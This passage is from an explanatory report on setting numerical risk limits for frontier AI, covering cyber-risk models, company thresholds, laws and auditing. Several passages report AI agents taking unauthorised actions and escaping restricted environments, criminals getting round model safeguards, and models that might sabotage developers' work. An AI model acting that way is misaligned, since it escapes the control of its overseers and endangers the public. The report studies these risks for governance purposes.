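The human experts' range for the ransomware model widened as they considered more capable AI. A minority of very high estimates pulled their average estimate of total damage above the middle half of the distribution. A regulator who used the average and one who used the median could therefore reach opposite verdicts from the same estimates.

The experts also differed in how well they judged their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's should normally give a wider range. The correlation measuring how closely each expert followed this pattern ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. One expert estimated that a factor would be three times lower with AI than the figure given for a world without it, apparently because they overlooked that figure. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet and consider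 them more useful for comparing risks.

The ASSURANCE results suggest that even these ranges are too narrow. The nine experts all worked on one finished model, with the same steps and starting figures. The seven teams at the ammonia plant each built their own model, and their definitions were the most important source of disagreement. If several teams built separate models of the same AI hazard, their estimates would probably differ by much more than the nine experts' did. That is a reason to do such an exercise, and Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that any attempt to standardise risk assessment should start with one.

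Better data would narrow the ranges too. Attackers reveal little about their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, so few people know how often each step fails. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* suggests using confidential data on incidents, benchmarks for skills such as deceiving people, and more detailed questions for the experts. It also recommends estimating rare, extreme losses separately, because people account for them poorly when asked for an average.

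That last change would also bring the results closer to an F-N curve. The models currently give average yearly damage in dollars. One of them describes an attack that cuts off electricity to about a million customers, but any deaths it caused would have to be converted into money. The nine scenarios also cover only part of cybercrime, so their sum is not the total risk from cyberattacks, let alone from a developer's other hazards.

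### Attackers who adapt

Unlike valves, criminals respond to better safeguards by looking for other methods. Suppose a gang can break into a company in three ways, with success rates of 10%, 8% and 7%. If the company halves the first rate to 5%, the gang switches to the second method, and the risk falls from 10% to 8%. In a model with only the first method, the risk would fall to 5%.

Ransomware shows how fast such changes happen. According to the researchers' figures, the average time between a break-in and the attack fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to less than 24 hours in 2023, probably because defenders got better at noticing intruders. In February 2024 the police disrupted LockBit, then a leading supplier of ransomware, and the number of groups listing victims rose from 43 to 68. LockBit's average ransom in the United States was about $53,000 from 2020 to 2023. Its customers' average was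 about $30,000 in 2024 and $5,000 in 2025.

Defenders also adapt, perhaps using AI, but the nine models leave this out because the researchers expect attackers to adopt AI faster. The researchers also assume that criminals have complete access to the AI's dangerous abilities, either by getting round a company's safeguards or by using an open-weight model. That is a reasonable way to study the danger, but a risk limit would apply to the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The researchers suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. It would be among the most important numbers in the calculation, and it could change overnight if someone discovered a new way round the safeguards.

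### Models that change and accidents that have not happened

The standard frequency for a tank failure stays useful for years because tanks change slowly, but AI models change quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% by October 2025. Newer models have since replaced all three, so a year-long trial can produce a sound result about a system that few people still use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus to this pace. It adds that a model's abilities also depend on how people instruct it and which tools they connect to it, so the risk can change even while the model stays the same.

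Analysts can partly avoid redoing the estimates for each new model by linking them to benchmark scores and looking up the new model's score. But this works only while the benchmark is hard enough to tell models apart and a given score corresponds to the same risk of real attacks.

As with the Air Force's launches, a clean record is weak evidence of a low accident rate. If accidents happen at a constant rate and there have been none in T years, the record can rule out only rates above about 3/T per year with 95% confidence. Showing that a developer meets HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 per year would take 15,000 years without a disaster. Five developers with three clean years each have 15 years together, which rules out only rates above about one disaster per developer every five years.

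Chemical engineers have the same problem with whole plants, and solve it by counting how often parts such as valves and pumps fail, then calculating the frequency for the plant. AI developers cannot do this because their systems have no such parts. Touzet and colleagues explain that training adjusts billions or trillions of internal values to fit data, so developers have no complete blueprint of how the system works.

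For cyberattacks, analysts can start from the frequency of attacks without AI and multiply it by the effect of AI. This method doesn't work for attacks that have never happened. If no amateur hacker has ever attacked the control systems of a uranium plant, the starting frequency is zero, and multiplying it by any effect of AI still gives zero. An analyst would have to invent a frequency instead. Loss of control over AI has no record without AI to start from, so estimates for it would be the least reliable, although it could be among the deadliest hazards.

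### One cause behind several hazards

A thief who copied a developer's most capable model could remove its safeguards and sell it to people planning cyberattacks or seeking biological or chemical weapons. A trick that defeats the safeguards could also help all of these people. At the invented chemical works, an earthquake that broke two tanks left expected deaths unchanged but made the worst disasters worse. Shared causes are likely to matter more in AI, because every hazard comes from the same model.

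Suppose the chance that someone steals the model is 1% per year, and that after a theft, each of the three kinds of misuse has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that year. Each hazard then has a frequency of 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ per year. If the three hazards were independent, the chance of at least two disasters in the same year would be about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Because all three depend on the theft, the chance is about 3 × 10⁻⁶, a hundred times higher.

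The three estimates also share errors. If the true chance of theft is 10% instead of 1%, all three frequencies are ten times too low, and so is their sum. At a chemical works, an estimate that is too low for one tank may be offset by one that is too high for another. Touzet and colleagues write that published estimates tend to neglect such dependencies. The nine cyber models account for some dependencies within an attack, but not for those between hazards. But a developer that makes theft ten times less likely would reduce all three risks at once, which few measures at a chemical works can do.

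### Unauthorised actions as near misses

Nuclear engineers also have few accidents to count, and partly make up for this with near misses, which they call precursors. When some safeguards fail and others hold, the engineers calculate how likely the event was to become a serious accident. Suppose a reactor loses its outside power and one of its two emergency generators doesn't start. The other starts, but generators of its kind fail once in 50 attempts. The event then had about a 2% chance of leaving the reactor without power. Adding up such chances over many reactors and years gives an estimate of how often to expect the full accident.

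In 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators disclosed cases in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) took actions that nobody had authorised. Unlike benchmark scores, these cases are evidence of what AI systems actually do. They are most relevant to loss of control and to cyberattacks by the systems themselves, and provide little evidence about whether a terrorist could make a pathogen.

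To use AI incidents as nuclear engineers use precursors, an analyst would need to know how many times agents ran without incident, because ten unauthorised actions in a thousand runs imply a far higher frequency than ten in a billion. Companies would also have to count the same things, since one might record every attempt to reach a forbidden website and another only successful break-ins. An agent that breaks a rule in a test with relaxed safeguards shows what it might do, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

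The larger difficulty is estimating the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed. The operator of a nuclear plant can test an emergency generator hundreds of times to estimate how often it fails. After an AI agent escapes its restricted environment, the outcome may depend on whether someone notices, what the agent was trying to do, and whether it could do serious damage if nobody stopped it. Nobody has measured how often these factors combine to cause deaths.

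Suppose companies had recorded three escapes in a million comparable runs, and one developer starts ten million runs a year. That developer should expect 30 escapes a year. To meet HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 per year for an accident that kills 50 or more people, the chance that an escape kills that many would have to be below about 1 in 150,000. The developer could estimate the number of escapes from the incident record, but would still need an argument that the chance of an escape killing 50 or more people is that low.

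## What AI developers limit now, and who could set and check numerical limits

AI developers rarely publish a numerical argument of that kind. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. Koessler and colleagues note that the commitments let companies define these thresholds by what a model can do, without estimating how likely harm is. Most published policies define them this way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve published policies and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

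### Thresholds in the current policies

The table compares the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks at three leading developers. The Anthropic column uses the July 2026 version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The other two columns use the versions of those developers' policies that Anterola and colleagues compared in the same month. "Uplift" means the help a model gives people beyond what they could do without it.

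| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, lower level | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Gives people with low to medium resources uplift that causes additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
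| Biological and chemical weapons, upper level | Replaces scarce experts in developing new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the laboratory work without human help | None |
| Cyberattacks, lower level | None | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
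| Cyberattacks, upper level | None | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack, without human help | None |

None of these definitions contains a probability. Google DeepMind's come closest to a risk limit because they refer to expected harm, but they don't quantify "severe scale". All three companies also have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic has another for AI systems that companies rely on heavily and that could plausibly sabotage their work in a way that makes a later global catastrophe more likely.

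The differences between the policies had consequences in April 2026. OpenAI treated its new model GPT-5.5 as having reached its lower cyber threshold, "High", and added safeguards and a programme of restricted access. In a test that requires a model to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. But Anthropic had removed its unfinished cyber category two months earlier, so Anterola and colleagues conclude that the result triggered nothing in its policy, although the company continued to test for cyber abilities.

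Companies can also change their thresholds. In the safety document for its model Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic wrote that a literal reading of its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered help that "many models already" gave, and that this reading did not match the risks it was worried about. By July it had changed the wording, so that a model now crosses the threshold if it can substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The new definition is clearer but probably harder for a model to cross. A developer that set its own numerical limit could change it just as easily.

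### Whether anything covers the total

Anthropic has begun to judge total risk. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that covers all its public models and some that only its staff use. Under the July policy, the report must assess the risk remaining from each type of threat after safeguards, give an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. This structure is similar to the one used for chemical works, but Anthropic has set no maximum for the overall risk.

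The assessments use mostly verbal grades. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a chapter on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The chapter's headings describe one kind of expected harm as "low" and the existence of a certain hidden flaw as "very unlikely". Such grades help a reader rank dangers, but nobody can add them together and compare the result with 1 in 5,000 per year unless the words stand for numbers.

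Anthropic's earlier policy made a stronger promise than its current one. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) repeated a 2023 commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 Anthropic separated what it will do by itself from what it recommends to the whole industry, and said that it could not commit to the recommendations on its own. It still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

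By November 2026 Anthropic had reached its own threshold for the automation of AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written that it did not think its newest released model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

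The two statements are compatible, but the difference could affect whether outside review is compulsory. The July policy requires it if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses this threshold and the public version leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance, asks for it. A company that has met the threshold through its expectations, without any single model having met it, might not need a reviewer unless the Trust asked for one.

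Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, who know industrial risk management, criticised early policies of this kind in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). They found no well-defined risk tolerance, no quantitative or semi-quantitative risk assessment, and no systematic search for risks. They wrote in February 2025 that no developer had explicitly set a tolerance. Each was setting one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and most outsiders could not tell what it was. Most of these researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that has reviewed company policies, so they are advocates as well as critics. But the more recent policies still lack the numbers they asked for.

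### What the laws specify

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks. Anterola and colleagues summarise the definition of a catastrophic risk as one that contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. In California, the harm must come from a single incident.

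The number of deaths in the American definition happens to be almost the same as in HSE's limit for major industrial sites, where the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people should be no more than 1 in 5,000 per year. The American definition includes no frequency, so a developer can tell which disasters it must try to prevent but not how unlikely it has to make them. California can penalise a company for not following its own safety framework, but it has no common limit to enforce across companies.

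If lawmakers meant the definition's two thresholds, 50 casualties and a billion dollars, to be equally bad, each casualty would be worth $20 million, far more than HSE's benchmark for preventing a death. But they may just have wanted round numbers, so a developer shouldn't use that figure to convert casualties into dollars when adding up its hazards.

European law comes closer to the industrial idea of total risk. For high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, the AI Act requires someone to judge that both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk are acceptable. The EU has postponed this duty until December 2027 at the earliest. However, the duty applies to a system with a particular use, and the Act does not define "acceptable" numerically.

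The same Act has other rules for general-purpose models. Koessler and colleagues quote its requirement that measures against systemic risks be proportionate to those risks, taking into account their "severity and probability". The EU's code of practice for these models expects developers to set acceptance criteria and leave a safety margin. This margin makes sense when estimates are uncertain, but its size means little without a fixed limit to measure it from.

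### From a limit to something measurable

Koessler and colleagues, Campos and colleagues, and Anterola and colleagues have proposed ways to connect a limit on harm with tests that a developer can run. In the method of Koessler and colleagues, a company or regulator sets a risk limit, models how AI could cause harm, and then finds the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. If a new AI model crosses it, the company applies the safeguards it prepared in advance.

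They deliberately leave room for judgement. A company might keep a capability threshold even though the estimates suggest it is too lax, if it has good reason to distrust the estimates or the capability has large benefits. When an estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, who might be able to veto the release, or it could have to run further tests with outside evaluators. They propose no figure for the limit.

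Campos and colleagues want a stricter link between risk tolerance and what companies measure. They define risk tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, and translate it into pairs of measurements. A key risk indicator measures the danger, for example through a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator measures the safeguards, for example through the share of harmful requests they stop. Under their proposal, a company that can't reach the required control level must pause development.

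The tolerance and the two indicators are linked, so any two determine the third. Suppose the tolerance for a disaster from biological misuse is 1 in 10,000 per year, and a model's test scores imply a chance of 1 in 100 per year without safeguards. The safeguards must then prevent at least 99% of these disasters. If the next model doubles that chance, they must prevent at least 99.5%.

But this works for only one hazard at a time. The tolerance covers all hazards combined, so the company would have to divide it among them before calculating any of the pairs, which is the apportionment problem again.

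For now, Campos and colleagues would accept a limit that sets a probability for a scenario described in words. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This illustrative limit is very loose by industrial standards. It would allow a 65% chance of at least one such event in ten years. HSE's limit for accidents with 50 or more deaths is 1 in 5,000 per year, which is 500 times lower, although damage to infrastructure need not kill anyone.

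Anterola and colleagues calculate dollar amounts for cybercrime damage. As in the nine cyberattack models, they estimate the yearly damage from each type of attack with and without AI, then add up the differences. They start from an estimate of $500 billion in cybercrime damage per year without AI, with a 90% confidence range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their results for a model as capable as Mythos Preview, open to the public, are as follows.

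| Extra cybercrime damage per year | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Simple attacks, such as fraudulent emails and common malware | 49.65 |
| More sophisticated attacks | 18.25 |
| Total | 67.9 |
| Total if defenders' use of AI prevented 75% of the damage from simple attacks | 30.7 |
| Reference level for comparison | 1 |

The estimate is about 68 times the reference level, so safeguards would have to cut the extra harm to about 1.5% of what public access would cause. Even at the low end of the range for existing damage, the total would be about $13.6 billion. The researchers therefore trust the conclusion about public access, but they don't trust the exact amounts because they chose many of the inputs themselves. For access restricted to trusted customers, the result could be above or below the reference level.

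The reference level is the least convincing part. The paper takes the billion dollars from California's definition, which applies to one incident, and compares it with worldwide damage over a year. Most of the paper's total comes from small crimes, none of which could cause a billion dollars of damage alone. The paper acknowledges the mismatch and treats the figure only as an order of magnitude. A limit on expected damage also has the same weakness as a limit on expected deaths, because it treats a million small frauds the same as one attack that blacks out a region if the expected damage is equal.

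Their trigger for extra safeguards is much simpler and does not depend on the dollar calculation. It applies as soon as a model completes the whole 32-step attack within a fixed number of attempts and a fixed computing budget, which no model released before 2026 had done. The researchers want testers to set the number of attempts in advance because it affects the result. For example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row.

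They could not produce a similar calculation for biological weapons. Some steps, such as choosing an agent, mainly require information, which a model can provide. Others require materials and hands-on skill, and few tests measure whether AI helps with these. For automated AI research, they use a change in the rate of progress instead of an amount of harm.

| Proposal | Number | Whether it caps a total |
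|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues | None proposed | Only if whoever sets the limit includes all hazards |
| Campos and colleagues | 10% per year for one scenario, as an example | The tolerance is an aggregate, but its indicators and example cover separate hazards |
| Anterola and colleagues | $1 billion of extra cybercrime damage per year, as a reference | It adds up types of cyberattack, but not the different hazards or the developers |

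### Who would check the number

In Britain, the operator of a major hazard site has to make its case to an inspector with legal powers. No body with such powers checks whether AI developers meet a common limit on risk. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe their cyber trigger as verifiable but not yet enforceable. They think the EU's code of practice or a successor to California's law could eventually make it enforceable.

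At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both bodies must approve the Risk Report if the company relies heavily on the argument that its competitors' models reduce its own contribution to the risk. An outside firm checks about once a year whether the company has followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk are right.

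When an outside reviewer assesses Anthropic's Risk Report itself, the reviewer receives a nearly complete version and publishes an opinion, in which they can disagree about the level of risk. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve them. These conditions are sensible, but a reviewer cannot stop a release. Anthropic calls the practice an experiment because there are no well-established organisations for such work. The August report also contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI, which may find errors but is not independent.

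Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. Until that happens, it suggests that standards bodies and auditors could do this voluntarily.

*Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Korea Times, argues that critical AI safety controls could be subject to rules like those for financial reporting. After a series of accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required managers of American listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and many companies also need an independent auditor to verify the assessment. The article also reports that Anthropic plans to put at least $1 billion over five years into a partnership with the consultancy Accenture to expand independent assessment, with another $1 billion from Accenture.

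The money could help to create a profession that hardly exists. But auditors who depend on developers for their funding would have a reason to be lenient, which is why Anthropic wants reviewers whose success does not depend entirely on developers. Auditing controls, such as whether two people approved a payment, is also easier than auditing a risk estimate. To check an estimate of cyber risk, an auditor would need to know how often banned users get in under false identities, how often people get round the model's safeguards, how often criminals take over customers' accounts, and how well the company protects the model from theft. Anterola and colleagues doubt that public data exist for all of these.

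Governments would have to supply part of the estimate. Koessler and colleagues point out that developers know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and about weak points in society. An assessor would need both to calculate the risk. The regulator could publish the number of attackers and the damage they could do, and the developer could supply only its test results and the measured strength of its safeguards.

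### Reasons to estimate low

A division of this kind would also limit manipulation. According to Koessler and colleagues, setting a limit in advance stops a company from seeing the estimate and then deciding that the risk is acceptable. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty in the calculation makes this easy to do and hard to detect. In the ASSURANCE exercise, seven honest teams produced very different risk estimates for the same ammonia plant, so a company could get a low estimate by choosing the right consultants.

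Koessler and colleagues suggest using more assessors, including outsiders, and splitting the work so that each assessor sees only one step. For a biological attack, different people could estimate the effect of AI on planning the attack, obtaining the agent, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it. No assessor would know what answer the company needed. This helps against a deliberate attempt to stay below a limit, but not against shared optimism. If all five assessors estimate their step a fifth too low, the product of their estimates is about a third of the true figure.

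The Dutch approach removes most of the opportunity for companies to choose their own assumptions, because the state prescribes both the frequencies and the software. AI is changing too fast for a table of standard frequencies to last for decades, but a regulator could publish one set of assumptions each year and require every developer to use it. The estimates would share the errors in those assumptions, but companies would have far less room to choose their own.

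### Uses that nobody foresaw

Developers can object that a general-purpose model is like electricity, because nobody can foresee everything people will do with it or hold the supplier responsible for all of it. Koessler and colleagues accept the point and reply that the regulator must specify which effects count. Specifying them narrows the developer's responsibility, but it doesn't help with dangers within that scope that nobody has thought of yet.

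Campos and colleagues want testers inside and outside the company to look for new dangers without a fixed list, and the company to revise its risk models when testers find one. They give biological risk as an example. Assessments once focused on what a model had learned in training, but when models became able to read very long documents, users could give them the missing knowledge during a conversation.

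Industrial calculations also leave out accidents that nobody thought of. But engineers have seen tanks fail for many decades, whereas AI developers discover new abilities in every generation of models, so a total risk estimate for AI would probably miss more of the risk. That is a good reason to set the limit well below the level society would tolerate, but not to go without a total, because a set of capability thresholds has the same gaps.

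Anthropic, expressing practical doubts common in the industry, says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a threshold has been crossed or which safeguards will be sufficient. It therefore prefers to require a strong argument for safety in each case, and concedes that companies may disagree about what a good argument is. HSE faced similar doubts and also relied mainly on argument, through the ALARP duty, but it kept a numerical limit for cases where argument was not enough.

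### Competition and benefits

If only one company adopted a strict limit, its competitors could overtake it. Anthropic gave this as its reason for rewriting its policy. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research. The argument is plausible, but every developer can use it, and together they could then run a risk that none would have chosen. The same argument supports an industry-wide limit.

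Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and opinions differ on how the stock market will affect these incentives. According to the Korea Times article, investors could become a stronger constituency for transparent safety practices, since an accident would cost them money. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where people discuss AI risk, as worrying that a listed company will be under more pressure to stay ahead. Shareholders would care about an accident that damages the company, but they have less reason to care whether a disaster bankrupts it or is a thousand times worse, because they can't lose more than they invested.

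Developers also argue that limits should take account of benefits. AI may help discover medicines or find flaws in software before criminals do, and the calculation by Anterola and colleagues leaves out all such defensive uses. Koessler and colleagues agree that a more beneficial activity can justify a higher limit. As an example, they describe how maritime regulators worked out from aviation how much benefit to society, measured by company revenue, should outweigh one death, and then applied the same ratio to ships.

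For AI, this ratio would permit more deaths as revenue grew, even if nobody had become better off per pound spent. According to The Korea Times, Anthropic's revenue grew about 14-fold in a year, so the number of permitted deaths would also have grown 14-fold. Revenue also leaves out the value of scientific discoveries, as Koessler and colleagues point out. The British framework avoids much of the problem, because neither the upper limit nor the ALARP duty requires anyone to calculate the total benefit of chlorine.

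### Three ways to introduce a limit

A numerical limit could serve as an internal target, a public commitment that auditors check, or a legal requirement.

| | Internal target | Published limit | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | The developer | The developer, perhaps after consulting the public | A legislature or regulator |
| Who checks the estimate | The developer's own staff and board | Outside auditors | A regulator with powers of inspection |
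| What happens if the risk is too high | The developer tightens its capability thresholds or safeguards | The developer reduces the risk or explains publicly why it has not | The regulator can demand changes or stop a release |
| Whether it can cap the industry's total | No | Only if the developers agree on shares | Yes, within one jurisdiction |

An internal target is the easiest numerical limit to introduce, and it is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend for now. A developer could set a target for total risk, divide it among its hazards, and use the shares to set its capability thresholds. Even a very uncertain estimate might show that one threshold allows a hundred times as much risk as another. But outsiders could not see the target, so they would not know whether it was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, or whether the company had changed it before a release.

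Publishing the limit would make such changes visible and let people compare companies. In California it might also make the limit enforceable, since the state can penalise a developer for not following its own framework, presumably including any maximum risk stated in it. Enforceability would make the limit more credible, but it would also give cautious company lawyers a strong reason to leave the number out or choose one the company could hardly fail to meet.

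Only the law can bind developers that would not adopt limits voluntarily. Koessler and colleagues and Campos and colleagues both hold that regulators should ultimately decide what risk is acceptable, as the FAA does for aircraft, because the people who bear the risk have no say in a company's decision. A regulator could also set a total risk limit for the industry and divide it among developers. It would need a lot of expertise, and Koessler and colleagues warn that it may have to make its own risk estimates to check those of the companies. A national limit would not bind developers in other countries, so Anthropic calls for governments to harmonise their rules and standards of evidence.

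A legislature that set a numerical limit now would do so before anyone had a reliable estimate to compare with it. The Dutch government had a similar experience with LPG stations, where it ran out of money after dealing with about a quarter of those that failed its risk limit. A more workable first step would be to require each developer to publish its estimated yearly chance of causing the disasters that California and New York already define. Each developer would give an estimate for each hazard and in total, with the range of uncertainty and the method. Assessors could then compare the estimates, as the ASSURANCE teams did, and find out where and why they differ.

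HSE followed this order in Britain, setting its numerical limit more than a decade after the calculations for Canvey Island. There may be less time with AI. A regulator could act sooner by setting a provisional limit at a level that would already be alarming, such as a 1 in 100 chance per year, across all of a developer's hazards, of a disaster that kills more than 50 people. That is 50 times looser than HSE's limit. A developer that could not credibly show that it met even this limit would have to reduce the risk before releasing a more capable model.
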